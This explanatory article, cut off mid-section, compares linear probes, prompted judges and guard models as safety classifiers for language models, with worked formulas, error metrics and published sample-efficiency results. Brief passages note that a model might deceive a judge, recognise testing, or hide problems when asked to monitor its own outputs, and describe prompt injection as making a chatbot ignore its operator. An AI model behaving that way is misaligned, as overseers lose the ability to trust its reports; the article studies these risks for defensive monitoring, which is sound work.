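# Linear Probes and Prompted Judges as Safety Classifiers: How Many Examples Each Needs and How Well the Results Hold

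## Three ways to build a safety classifier

A safety classifier is a program that decides whether text passing between a person and a language model is harmful. The text may be the person's prompt, the model's reply or the whole conversation so far. Companies run such classifiers alongside their chatbots because models trained to refuse harmful requests still answer some of them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives this as Google DeepMind's reason for monitoring prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. A separate check lets the company block a reply or pass the case on for closer inspection.

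Developers build safety classifiers in three main ways. A linear probe is a small formula that takes the numbers the model being guarded computes internally while it processes text. A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model that receives written instructions along with the text and returns a verdict. A guard model is a language model that a developer has retrained on texts already labelled "harmful" or "harmless" by a person or another model. Judges and guard models both work from the visible text, so *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) groups them as "text monitors". The approaches also differ in how fast they improve as a developer adds labels.

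Two prompts show how each method works: "How do I make a cake?" and "How do I make a bomb?" They differ by one word, so a classifier has to tell them apart by what the person wants to make.

### Linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, and each list holds 8,192 numbers. The model learns to encode information in these numbers during training, without anyone assigning them meanings, and a weighted sum of the numbers can recover much of that information.

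Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted small classifiers, or probes, to the layers of image-recognition networks to measure what each layer had learned without affecting the network. Accuracy depended on the layer. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, the probes' error rate fell from 94% near the input to 31% near the output. In language models, the best layer is often well before the last. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, chose a point about three quarters of the way through OpenAI's GPT-4o, while McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, used layer 31 of Llama's 80.

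The formula for a linear probe is

score = sigmoid(w·x + b)

Here x is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The term w·x is the sum of the numbers in x, each multiplied by its weight. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), then converts the total, z = w·x + b, to a number between 0 and 1.

With activations of only three numbers the sum fits on one line. Suppose training has produced the weights w = (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) and the constant b = −1.0, and the cake prompt gives the activation x = (0.2, 0.9, 0.4). Then

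w·x + b = 0.4 − 0.9 + 0.2 − 1.0 = −1.3, and sigmoid(−1.3) ≈ 0.21.

If the bomb prompt gives x = (1.5, 0.3, 0.8), then

w·x + b = 3.0 − 0.3 + 0.4 − 1.0 = 2.1, and sigmoid(2.1) ≈ 0.89.

A developer who sets the threshold at 0.5 flags the second prompt and lets the first one through.

Training means finding w and b. The usual method is logistic regression, which adjusts them until labelled harmful texts score near 1 and harmless ones near 0. The problem is convex, as Alain and Bengio point out, so the search cannot get stuck at a solution that is better than those nearby but worse than the best one. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, use a cruder method that needs no search. They set w to the difference between the average activations of rule-abiding and rule-breaking texts.

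One complication remains. A prompt has many tokens, each with its own activation, and the classifier owes one score for the whole text. The rule that gets from many to one is called pooling. McKenzie and colleagues tried six:

| Pooling rule | How it produces one score |
|---|---|
| Mean | Average the token scores |
| Maximum | Take the highest token score |
| Last token | Take the score of the final token |
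| Maximum of rolling means | Average each run of neighbouring tokens (40 in their tests), then take the highest average |
| Softmax | Take a weighted average in which higher-scoring tokens count for more |
| Attention | Take a weighted average in which a second set of learned weights sets how much each token counts |

Averaging the raw scores (the values before the sigmoid) gives the same result as averaging the activations and then scoring the average, so x in the worked example can stand for the average activation over a whole prompt. The choice of pooling rule can change the classification. Suppose a text has twenty tokens, nineteen with a raw score of −1 and one with a raw score of 4. The mean is −0.75, which the sigmoid turns into 0.32, below the threshold. The maximum is 4, which becomes 0.98, above the threshold. Averaging can therefore miss a short harmful request in a long harmless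 text. Taking the maximum avoids that but makes the classification depend on a single token. Even a weighted average can give one word too much influence. The attention probe that McKenzie and colleagues trained to detect high-stakes situations flagged a question about carrying a food delivery through emergency exit doors, and stopped flagging it when they deleted "emergency".

Systems that check a reply while the model is still writing it need a score at every token, but the labels usually cover only the finished exchange. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system Anthropic built for production use, which handles this by averaging the raw scores over a sliding window during training, so that one token with an unusually high score isn't enough to classify a sequence as harmful. The system's probe can also take concatenated activations from several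 layers.

A probe requires access to the model's activations. The company that runs the model has this access, as does anyone with an open-weight model, but a customer who only receives text does not. A probe also works for only one model. Another model's activations may have a different length, and even at the same length the numbers represent different information, so the old weights won't work. After retraining the guarded model, the developer needs to recheck the probe and may need to refit it.

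### Prompted judges

To build a judge, the developer writes a policy describing what counts as harmful, adds the text and asks a model for a verdict. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) combined an instruction, a policy and the content into one input. Tillman and Mossing used a shorter template. They put the passage between two tags, asked whether it contained a named category of content, such as violence, and allowed only "Yes" or "No" as an answer.

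The one-word verdict conceals a finer measurement. Before a language model outputs a token, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a more probable token. Tillman and Mossing took the logit for "Yes" minus the logit for "No" as the judge's score. Suppose the bomb prompt yields 6.0 for "Yes" and 3.0 for "No". The difference is 3.0. If the cake prompt yields 1.5 and 5.5, the difference is −4.0. To turn these into probabilities, one compares the two answers and ignores every other token:

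P(Yes) = e^(Yes) / (e^(Yes) + e^(No)) = sigmoid(Yes − No)

That gives 0.95 for the bomb and 0.02 for the cake. *Using Foundation Models to Detect Policy Violations with Minimal Supervision* (2023) uses the model's probability for "Yes" directly, which is almost the same when the prompt leads the model to give very little probability to words other than "Yes" and "No".

This kind of judge uses the same sigmoid as the probe. The model computes each logit as a weighted sum of its final activations, so the "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit is also a weighted sum of those activations. The judge is therefore in effect a linear probe on the last layer, with weights learned during the model's general training. The policy and the question influence the activations. Tillman and Mossing also tested a hybrid they call prompted probing, which asks the model the safety question and then applies a trained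 linear probe to the activations at the last token.

Not every judge yields a score this way. McKenzie and colleagues found that models often refused to answer about unpleasant texts, so they supplied two answers, "high-stakes" and "low-stakes", and compared the probabilities the model assigned to them. Kramár and colleagues let Gemini write its reply and then extracted the decision from it, which gives a yes or a no and leaves the developer no threshold to adjust.

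A judge needs no labelled examples in principle. A developer can still paste a few into the prompt, and the result remains a judge because the model's weights do not change. In practice labels also slip in by another door. McKenzie and colleagues wrote four prompt templates and compared them on labelled development data to choose one for each model. A comparison that credits such a judge with zero labels is slightly generous to it. (The same caution applies to probes, since choosing a layer uses labels as well.)

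### Guard models

A developer makes a guard model by fine-tuning an existing language model on labelled examples, adjusting its weights after each batch to make the correct labels more probable outputs. A guard model usually has billions of weights to learn, compared with 8,192 for a linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B, but the guard model's weights start from values that already encode a great deal about language.

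Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) at Meta built the best-known early example, *Llama Guard*, from the version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. They took opening prompts from a public Anthropic dataset, generated a mix of compliant and refusing replies, and had in-house specialists label both the prompts and the replies. This produced 13,997 labelled prompt-reply pairs, and they used three quarters for training. Criminal planning accounted for 3,915 of the prompts, but suicide and self-harm for only 89.

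Llama Guard's input, much like a judge's, contains a numbered list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and an instruction to assess either the user or the assistant. The correct output is "safe" for the cake prompt, and "unsafe" followed by the category's code on the next line for the bomb prompt. The probability of the first token serves as the score. To make the model use the list of categories as well as the conversation, Inan and colleagues deleted the violated category from the list in some training examples and changed the label to "safe".

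Later guards follow the same plan with far more data. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of guards from Alibaba in three sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion weights, trained on more than 1.19 million examples. Large Qwen models supplied many of the labels by vote, and the team checked the result against a small set labelled by people. The data includes similar-looking pairs with different labels, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the guard does not learn to treat the word "make" as a warning sign. A third label, "controversial", covers texts on which reasonable policies differ. To find them, the team trained a lenient and a strict classifier on one half of the data, then applied this label to texts in the other half that the two classified differently. One version of Qwen3Guard scores each token as it arrives and can interrupt a reply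 midway. Researchers still use the family for comparison, as *PGuard* (2026) did in November 2026.

A guard model requires a labelled corpus, which determines what the guard treats as harmful, so a company with different rules may have to relabel the data. Some newer guards are meant to avoid this by accepting the rules as input, as a prompted judge does. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) tested one of them, gpt-oss-safeguard, an October 2025 model trained to reason from whatever policy the user supplies. *TRACE* (2026) lists another, Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard, which accepts user-defined categories.

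A classifier that is given a written rule might not base its verdict on that rule. Sadhu and colleagues replaced the rule in one policy-reading guard's input with its permissive counterpart. The guard's verdicts barely changed, even though it had pointed to the right clause more than 90% of the time. The same test would be useful to developers who rely on a written policy, with either a guard or a judge.

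### Error rates and AUROC

All three methods produce a score or a verdict, so the same measures apply to them. The table lists ten prompts with invented scores, highest first. The bomb and cake prompts have the same scores as in the worked probe example.

| Prompt | True label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Write a threatening letter to my neighbour | Harmful | 0.95 |
| How do I make a bomb? | Harmful | 0.89 |
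| How do I kill a frozen computer program? | Harmless | 0.81 |
| Help me read my ex-partner's email in secret | Harmful | 0.74 |
| Write a joke that demeans my colleague's religion | Harmful | 0.62 |
| Which cleaning products are unsafe to mix? | Harmless | 0.55 |
| What happens at a murder trial? | Harmless | 0.33 |
| Tell a bedtime story in which Grandpa explains how to build explosives | Harmful | 0.27 |
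| How do I make a cake? | Harmless | 0.21 |
| Translate "good morning" into French | Harmless | 0.04 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags the six highest-scoring prompts. These include two of the five harmless prompts, so the false positive rate is 40%. The classifier misses one of the five harmful prompts, the bedtime story, so the false negative rate is 20%. Recall, the share of harmful prompts caught, is 80%. The question about the frozen program is a hard negative, meaning a harmless text that resembles a harmful one.

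Both rates change with the threshold, but AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. Five harmful and five harmless prompts make 25 pairs. The top two harmful prompts score above all five harmless ones, the next two score above four each, and the fifth, the bedtime story, scores above two. The harmful prompt therefore scores higher in 20 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.80. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

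A classifier can have a respectable AUROC but perform poorly at the low false positive rates needed in ordinary traffic, where harmful prompts are rare. If 100 prompts in 100,000 are harmful, a classifier with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate catches 80 of them but also flags 999 harmless prompts, so more than nine in ten flags are false alarms. Many studies therefore fix a low false positive rate, commonly 1%, and measure recall at that rate. The ten examples in the table are too few for this, because one false alarm among the five harmless prompts already gives a false positive rate of 20%. At that rate, with the threshold at 0.6, recall is 80%. Allowing no false alarms requires a threshold above 0.81, which lowers recall to 40%.

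Papers on guard models often report F1 instead, the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of flags that are correct). At the 0.5 threshold, precision is 4/6 and F1 is 0.73. F1 depends on the threshold and on how many of the test examples are harmful, so F1 scores from different test sets are hard to compare. A developer who fixes a false positive rate sets the threshold on one set of examples and then applies it to another, so the actual rate can differ from the target. Guan and colleagues therefore report both rates, and the gap between them is a calibration problem.

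## What sample efficiency means and why a probe can learn from few examples

A method is sample-efficient if it reaches a given performance with few labelled examples. To measure this, researchers train the same classifier on, say, 32, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples, test each version on the same unseen data, and plot a learning curve of performance against the number of training examples.

A prompted judge's curve is flat, at the performance its written instructions give it. A linear probe's curve starts at an AUROC of 0.5 and climbs as labels are added. The crossover point is the number of labels at which the probe's curve rises above the judge's.

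Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, fitted a formula to curves of this kind. They measured error as 1 − AUROC, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 is perfect:

error = floor + (0.5 − floor) × D₀ / (D + D₀)

D is the number of labels, and the floor is the error that remains no matter how many labels the developer adds. D₀ is the number of labels needed to bring the error halfway from guessing down to the floor. In one task, probes that read every layer of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models had to tell true statements from false ones. For the smallest model, with 0.5 billion weights, the floor was about 0.18 and D₀ was 8,200. For the largest, with 72 billion, the floor was about 0.06 and D₀ was 240.

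The formula gives the number of labels at which a probe overtakes a given judge. If a judge has an AUROC of 0.80 on this task (an error of 0.20), a probe on the largest model overtakes it at about 500 labels, and a probe on the smallest at roughly 100,000. If a better prompt raises the judge's AUROC to 0.90, the probe on the largest model needs a little over 2,000 labels. The probe on the smallest model can no longer overtake the judge, because the probe's error stays above 0.10 however many labels it is trained on.

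A weak judge therefore makes a probe look sample-efficient. Tillman and Mossing drew their judge as a horizontal line across their probes' curves, and they warn that the line is probably too low because they put little work into the prompt and did not let the model reason before it answered.

Real learning curves can also depart from the formula. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, reviewed the evidence and found that many curves follow a power law or an exponential, but no single shape fits all. Some classifiers even get worse with more data.

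### The labels a headline number leaves out

"Trained on 32 examples" can mean very different amounts of labelling. Tillman and Mossing's plots count only the positive examples, such as passages that contain harassment. Their training sets for harassment and violence have equal numbers of positives and negatives, so a point at 32 represents 64 labels. They also compared layers and regularisation strengths (explained below) before choosing one of each, and a developer with only 64 labels could not make those choices as reliably.

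How well a chosen prompt performs can depend heavily on how many labeled examples were used to choose it. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) chose prompts using only the few examples that the method was supposed to need. These prompts did barely better than randomly chosen ones, and much worse than prompts chosen with a larger set of held-out examples. Earlier work had used such sets without including them in the reported number of examples.

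Synthetic data is another case where labels are easy to overlook, because a language model can write an example and its label together. For one of their datasets, Wu and Wei had Anthropic's Claude rewrite harmful requests from 31 public collections and produce a harmless version of each. For example, replacing "twenty pound" with "stage money" made a request about printing passable banknotes at home harmless. The probe still learns from the labels in such data, including any mistakes the language model made, even when a developer can truthfully report that nobody labelled it by hand.

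An invented budget shows how much the headline figure can omit. In the last column, the developer downloads a guard already trained on about as many examples as Llama Guard was.

| Labels used for | Linear probe | Prompted judge | Ready-made guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful training examples | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless training examples | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Choosing a layer or a prompt | 200 | 200 | 0 |
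| Setting a threshold | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| The guard's original training | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Total | 764 | 700 | 10,500 |

The headline numbers would be 32, 0 and 0. For a developer who starts with nothing, the probe needs only 64 more labels than the judge. That developer doesn't have to collect the guard's 10,000 labels, but those labels matter when comparing how efficiently each method learns.

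### Finding a direction among existing features

A language model's activations already encode many things that a classifier starting from raw text would have to learn from its labels, such as what explosives are and that a bedtime story can contain instructions for making them. A probe only has to learn from its labels which direction in the activations separates harmful texts from harmless ones.

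Wu and Wei's curves support this explanation. D₀ fell as models grew, roughly in proportion to the inverse square root of model size, so a probe on a model four times as large needed about half as many labels to get halfway to its floor. Larger models have longer activations, which give the probe more weights to fit, so D₀ would have risen if each weight needed its own share of labels.

A probe can also learn from few examples because the test is easy. On several public safety datasets, a probe on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 was close to its ceiling with 32 labeled examples. Wu and Wei attribute this to wording that reveals the label, and they built their own datasets from pairs of texts that differ only in the words that decide the label.

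### Why perfect training accuracy proves nothing

A probe trained on 32 examples from Llama-3.3-70B, whose activations have 8,192 numbers, would almost certainly classify all 32 correctly no matter how they were labeled.

In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many ways of labelling p points allow a flat boundary to separate the two classes. For boundaries through the origin in N dimensions, the number is

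C(p, N) = 2 × Σ binom(p − 1, k), summed over k = 0, 1, …, N − 1

where binom(p − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from p − 1. The formula assumes that the points have no accidental alignments. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a proof that adds one point at a time. Any labelling that was separable before stays separable with at least one label for the new point. If a separating boundary can pass exactly through the new point, a tiny shift puts the point on either side, so both labels work.

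A probe's constant b lets its boundary lie away from the origin, which has the effect of adding one dimension, so N is 8,193. For 32 examples, the formula gives 2³², or 4,294,967,296, separable labellings, which is every possible labelling. A developer could therefore label the examples at random and still get perfect training accuracy. Even with 16,386 examples, half of all labellings would be separable.

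A classifier with more dimensions than examples can still work on new texts because real labels are not random. Similar texts tend to have similar activations and the same label, so a boundary fitted to a few of them often works for others, though only a test on new examples can show whether it does. Teachers of pattern recognition used to conclude from the mathematics of random labels, which is correct, that nobody should train such a classifier. 37steps' blog post *Curse of dimensionality* is by a lecturer who taught that conclusion for 25 years and then dropped it.

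Even a test on new examples can mislead if the probe has memorised particular words. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) checks for this by giving each word a random label and keeping that label wherever the word appears. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. In the paper's part-of-speech experiments, linear probes had higher selectivity than small neural networks of similar accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, concludes that when selectivity is low, nobody can tell whether the probe relies on the intended property or on something incidental.

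### Four points and many lines

A probe can fit its training data and still misclassify new prompts, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose each activation has two numbers. The first, x₁, tracks the person's intent, and the second, x₂, tracks alarming vocabulary. The first four prompts in the table are the training data, and the last two are the test data. Each of the three rules flags a prompt when the rule's condition holds.

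| Prompt | True label | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ > 1.5 | x₂ > 1.5 | x₁ + x₂ > 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I make a bomb? | Harmful | 2 | 3 | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Write a threatening letter to my neighbour | Harmful | 3 | 2 | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| How do I sharpen a kitchen knife? | Harmless | 0 | 1 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| How do I make a cake? | Harmless | 1 | 0 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| New: How do I kill a frozen computer program? | Harmless | 0.5 | 3 | Pass | Flag | Flag |
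| New: Help me read my ex-partner's email in secret | Harmful | 3 | 0.5 | Flag | Pass | Flag |

All three rules classify every training prompt correctly, so the four training labels give no reason to prefer the intent rule. On the two new prompts, the intent rule gets both right, the combined rule gets one right, and the vocabulary rule gets both wrong.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how probes trained to recognise true statements failed on simple negations. One explanation it cites is that the probes had learned features that only correlated with truth in the training data.

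Regularisation gives the training procedure a way to choose among the lines. Logistic regression with the usual penalty minimises

Σ log(1 + e^(−y(w·x + b))) + λ‖w‖²

where y is +1 for a harmful example and −1 for a harmless one, ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, a developer could double w and b for any separating line and always lower the total, so the weights would grow forever. The penalty keeps them small. Small weights can give the training examples clearly different scores only if the boundary is far from the nearest examples, so the penalty favours a line with a wide gap on either side.

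In the example, the line with the widest gap is the combined rule. Regularisation avoids the worst choice but isn't enough to identify intent as the feature that matters. If the developer adds just one more example to the training set, the frozen-program prompt labelled as harmless, the widest-gap rule becomes 3x₁ + 0.5x₂ > 5.25, which classifies all six prompts correctly. A well-chosen hard negative can help more than many further examples like the first four.

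With thousands of dimensions and few examples, the penalty often has to be strong. Tillman and Mossing got their best results on raw activations with a penalty a thousand times stronger than the default in scikit-learn, the software library they used.

### Simple classifiers that win early and lose later

A developer can also reduce the number of labels needed by choosing a simpler way to find the weights. Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, compared logistic regression with naive Bayes, which models each class separately and treats every feature as independent of the others. When the features are continuous, naive Bayes gives each one the weight

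wᵢ = (average of xᵢ in harmful texts − average of xᵢ in harmless texts) / variance of xᵢ

Without the division by the variance, this is the difference-of-averages probe that Sadhu and colleagues used.

Naive Bayes needs few examples because it only has to estimate averages and variances for each feature. The chance that any one estimate is badly wrong falls exponentially as examples are added, so the number of examples needed to keep the estimates for all n features accurate grows only with log n. Doubling the number of features from 8,192 to 16,384 raises the natural logarithm only from about 9.0 to 9.7. Logistic regression fits its weights jointly and may need a number of examples proportional to n, so doubling the features can double the number of examples needed.

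Naive Bayes ignores the fact that features usually depend on one another, and with unlimited data logistic regression is at least as accurate. Ng and Jordan therefore predicted that naive Bayes would often be more accurate with few examples, and that logistic regression would catch up or overtake it as examples were added. Their experiments on 15 small datasets mostly matched this prediction. In the few cases where logistic regression never caught up, the dataset was usually too small for it to do so.

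Their comparison put logistic regression at a disadvantage, because when many lines separated the training data, they picked one at random, whereas a modern probe uses regularisation to pick a sensible one. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran a test closer to modern probing in *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*. They trained naive Bayes and regularised logistic regression on the outputs of seven image models, using two datasets. Naive Bayes needed fewer examples to approach its own final accuracy in all 14 combinations of model and dataset, but it beat logistic regression at small samples and lost at large ones in only 8. Six of those 8 came from the three models trained on labelled or captioned images. The other four models, trained on images alone, showed the pattern in 2 of their 8 cases. Since language models also do most of their learning without labels, naive Bayes's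 small-sample advantage may be weaker for probes on text.

The same trade-off appears in Wu and Wei's comparison of two logistic regression probes, their all-layer probe and a simpler one that reads a single layer at the last token. On the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5, the simple probe had 3,584 weights and the all-layer probe had 100,352. On the 32-billion-weight version, the simple probe judged truth better with up to about 9,100 labels, and the all-layer probe did better with more.

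### Specifying harm by example or by rule

Developers can use labelled examples or a written policy to define what a classifier should flag. A policy can cover cases that nobody has collected, and developers can change it in an afternoon. But its wording may be vague, and the model may interpret it differently from the person who wrote it. Labelled examples show exactly how particular cases should be classified, but the classifier has to infer the rest.

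Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, fine-tuned a small language model in two ways, once with an ordinary classification layer and once with a prompt that put the task as a question or a sentence to complete. They then measured how many more examples the first version needed to match the second. The value of the prompt depended on the task. It saved about 3,500 examples on one task of judging whether a sentence follows from another, 750 on yes-or-no questions about a passage, and 280 on a smaller sentence-pair task. On a test of word meanings, the prompted version needed about 420 more examples than the ordinary one.

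OpenAI describes a similar trade-off for gpt-oss-safeguard, its model that classifies content using a written policy. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends this approach when a harm is new or changing, or when developers lack enough samples to train a good classifier. *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* states that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still do better.

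Joshua Engels, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind and helped build the Gemini probes, thinks that a language model is usually the better choice for classification. Writing in a personal capacity, he makes four exceptions:

- **Efficiency.** A probe is extremely cheap and fast when it reads activations that the guarded model has already computed.
- **Distrust of the model's output.** A model that deceives people, or that recognises when it is being tested, might not answer a judge's question honestly. Its activations might still reveal the behaviour.
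- **Elicitation.** The model may have the necessary knowledge when nobody can find a prompt that brings it out. Labelled examples then show what the developer wants.
- **Calibration.** A model may be poor at stating how confident it is, even when its activations hold that information.

Efficiency is especially important for a safety classifier because it may have to check every message. Distrust of a model's answers matters most when the model judges its own outputs. Tillman and Mossing suggest that the monitoring question itself could prompt such a model to hide problems with those outputs. A probe avoids this risk if it reads the original activations without asking the model anything.

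Of the exceptions, elicitation depends most directly on the number of labels. If a clear policy already describes the boundary, the judge starts with a high AUROC, and a probe may need thousands of examples to match it. If the boundary is easier to recognise than to describe, a few dozen examples may be enough. Better calibration would not change how many examples the probe needs to match the judge's AUROC, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

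## Measured results with few labels

An early claim that a safety probe needs fewer than 100 examples comes from Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues (2024), in *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models*. They fitted linear probes to Qwen2.5-0.5B, an Alibaba model with half a billion weights, and compared them with GPT-4o, then among OpenAI's most capable models. Each activation in the small model has 896 numbers, so a probe has 897 values to learn, including the constant. (They call the method penalised logistic regression, but the software routine they chose fits a weighted sum to targets of +1 and −1 by least squares. The result is still a linear probe.)

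The content safety dataset contained 2,500 unsafe questions from SALAD-Data and 2,500 harmless opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, both public collections. The dataset for prompt injection, in which a user tries to make a chatbot ignore its operator's instructions, contained 5,000 examples from a single collection. About 1,700 examples from each dataset were kept for testing, and between 5 and 3,000 of the rest were used for training. Performance was measured by weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores of the classes, weighting each class in proportion to its size.

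| Task | GPT-4o's F1 | Layer the probe reads (of 24) | Examples needed to match or pass GPT-4o | Probe's F1 at that point | Probe's best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content safety | 0.82 | 5 | 15 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Content safety | 0.82 | 12 | 15 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Content safety | 0.82 | 24 | 35 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Prompt injection | 0.92 | 1 | 900 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Prompt injection | 0.92 | 12 | 55 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
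| Prompt injection | 0.92 | 24 | 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

For content safety, any of the three layers would be adequate. For prompt injection, only the middle layer needed fewer than 100 examples, while the last layer needed 1,000. Sawtell and colleagues identified the best layer by scoring every layer on the test examples, and the figure of 55 does not include those examples' labels.

The content-safety comparison also puts GPT-4o at a disadvantage. Every unsafe text came from one collection and every safe text from the other, so a probe could score well just by telling the collections apart. GPT-4o had no examples to learn that shortcut from. F1 also depends on the threshold for calling a text unsafe, which a probe learns from the dataset's labels. A judge with a higher threshold than SALAD-Data's would lose points even if it ranked all the texts correctly.

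Llama Guard 3, a later version of Meta's guard model, showed a similar pattern. The version with 1 billion weights reached an F1 of 0.65 with its own verdicts, while a probe on its seventh layer reached 0.77 with 15 examples. The probe may have scored higher because the guard uses a different boundary between the two classes, or because the probe relied partly on differences between the sources of the texts.

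Sawtell and colleagues also tested 66 categories, consisting of "safe" and 65 kinds of harm. With 35 examples, the probe on layer 12 reached a weighted F1 of 0.45, passing GPT-4o's 0.44. This is no evidence that the probe had learned to tell kinds of harm apart. Thirty-five examples cannot cover 66 categories, and because about half the test texts were safe, a classifier that recognised all the safe texts but assigned the wrong kind of harm to every harmful one would score about 0.50.

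### How much an easy dataset can explain

Wu and Wei measured how often classifiers can use shortcuts of this kind on public safety datasets. They trained a classifier on 14 datasets using only which words and phrases each text contains, and its AUROC was between 0.70 and 1.00 on all of them. With only 32 labels, their all-layer probe of Qwen2.5-7B reached an AUROC of at least 0.90 on 7 of the 14.

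With 32 labels, the same probe on the same model performed close to chance on the paper's true-or-false task, where vocabulary does not reveal the answer. Even on the 72-billion-parameter model, the learning-curve formula gives an AUROC of about 0.55 at 32 labels and 0.86 at 1,000.

A result such as "0.90 with 32 labels" therefore means little without the score of a word-count classifier trained on the same labels. Sawtell and colleagues do not report that comparison, but McKenzie and colleagues do, and their probe beat the word-count classifier by a wide margin on the outside test sets described below.

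### Asking the question before reading the activations

Tillman and Mossing ran a fuller comparison at OpenAI in April 2025. Experts had labelled 2,610 passages for several kinds of restricted content, and the study used two kinds with many positive examples, harassment and violence. It added two tasks unrelated to moderation: detecting GPT-4o's own false answers to SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions chosen to be hard for it, and telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones.

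All the methods used the same version of GPT-4o:

- The **judge** answered "Yes" or "No" with no labelled examples.
- The **plain probe** read the activation at the last token of the passage.
- The **prompted probe** read the activation at the last token after a question about the passage.
- The **sparse-autoencoder probe** read a translated version of the activations.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary. Many entries in such dictionaries correspond to a recognisable idea. Tillman and Mossing used a dictionary of about half a million entries, of which 64 on average were active at each token. They took each entry's highest value in the passage, kept the 1,000 entries for which the average of this value differed most between the two classes, and fitted logistic regression to those. The method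 needs fewer labels but more computation in advance, since the autoencoder was trained on 136 billion tokens of general text and 7.7 billion of chat.

The prompted probe needed the fewest labels. It beat the plain probe, especially when labels were scarce. The judge was a strong baseline, and the probes could beat it only with enough training data. With plenty of labels, the sparse-autoencoder probe did about as well as the prompted probe.

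Tillman and Mossing show the crossover points only as lines on a graph, but the size of the dataset limits how high they can be. A fifth of the passages went into the test set, including 149 with harassment and 222 with violence, which left roughly 600 harassment passages and 900 violence passages for training. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, any crossover came at or before about 1,200 labels for harassment and 1,800 for violence. The test set is also too small to distinguish similar results reliably. With 149 positives and 373 negatives, an AUROC near 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.018, so a difference of 0.01 between curves may be due to chance.

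The probes beat the judge most clearly on the SimpleQA task, where all of them were much better at detecting false answers. The judge had to say whether an answer from the same model was correct, on questions selected because the model tends to get them wrong. The activations still held information that the "Yes" and "No" logits did not reflect. This is a case of the elicitation problem that Engels describes, and the probes' advantage may not carry over to harassment, which GPT-4o can recognise when asked.

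Tillman and Mossing suggest that adding a question helps the probe, even though the probe ignores the model's answer, because the question makes the model gather its information about, say, violence into the activation at the last token. Without the question, that activation would mostly carry whatever helps the model continue the conversation, so a plain probe would need more labels to find the fainter signal among thousands of numbers. This remains a hypothesis, since the study did not trace how the information moves through the model.

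The question can go before the passage, after it, or in both places. Using both worked slightly better. Placing it only at the end takes less compute when a developer monitors many categories, because the model can process the passage once and then read a short question for each category. The extra accuracy from adding a question still requires a second pass over the text, which a plain probe does not need.

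### Combining the methods, and doing without labels

A prompted probe already requires the model to read the question, so the same pass can also produce the model's answer. Tillman and Mossing trained a second classifier on the probe's score and the judge's score together, and it performed about as well as the better of the two. The combination could still be useful to a developer with few labels, because it can rely more on the judge at first and more on the probe as labels accumulate. Adding the question to the sparse-autoencoder method brought little further gain.

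The sparse-autoencoder probe did worse than the other probes on film reviews when labels were few. Most of the information about a review's verdict seems to be at the last token, so taking the highest value across all tokens added noise. A version that read only the last token did better. Tillman and Mossing also note that two other research groups, using a wider range of datasets, rarely found sparse autoencoders better than the best alternative. The evidence that prompted probing saves labels is less mixed than the evidence for autoencoders, though it too comes mainly from one model.

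They also tried finding a direction without labels. They asked the model the safety question about every passage, took the differences between pairs of activations, and found the direction along which those differences varied most. They used labels only to decide which end of the direction meant "harmful". With little data, this method did about as well as a prompted probe in some tests, but it never beat the judge. Since both methods require asking the model the same question, a developer with no labels would do better to use the judge's answer.

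### Thirty-two examples on top of 8,000

McKenzie and colleagues reported a striking gain from 32 examples, but they added those examples to a much larger training set. Their probes detect "high-stakes" conversations, in which a model's output could have serious consequences. This category only partly overlaps with harmful requests, since a patient's question about chest pain, for example, is high-stakes but harmless.

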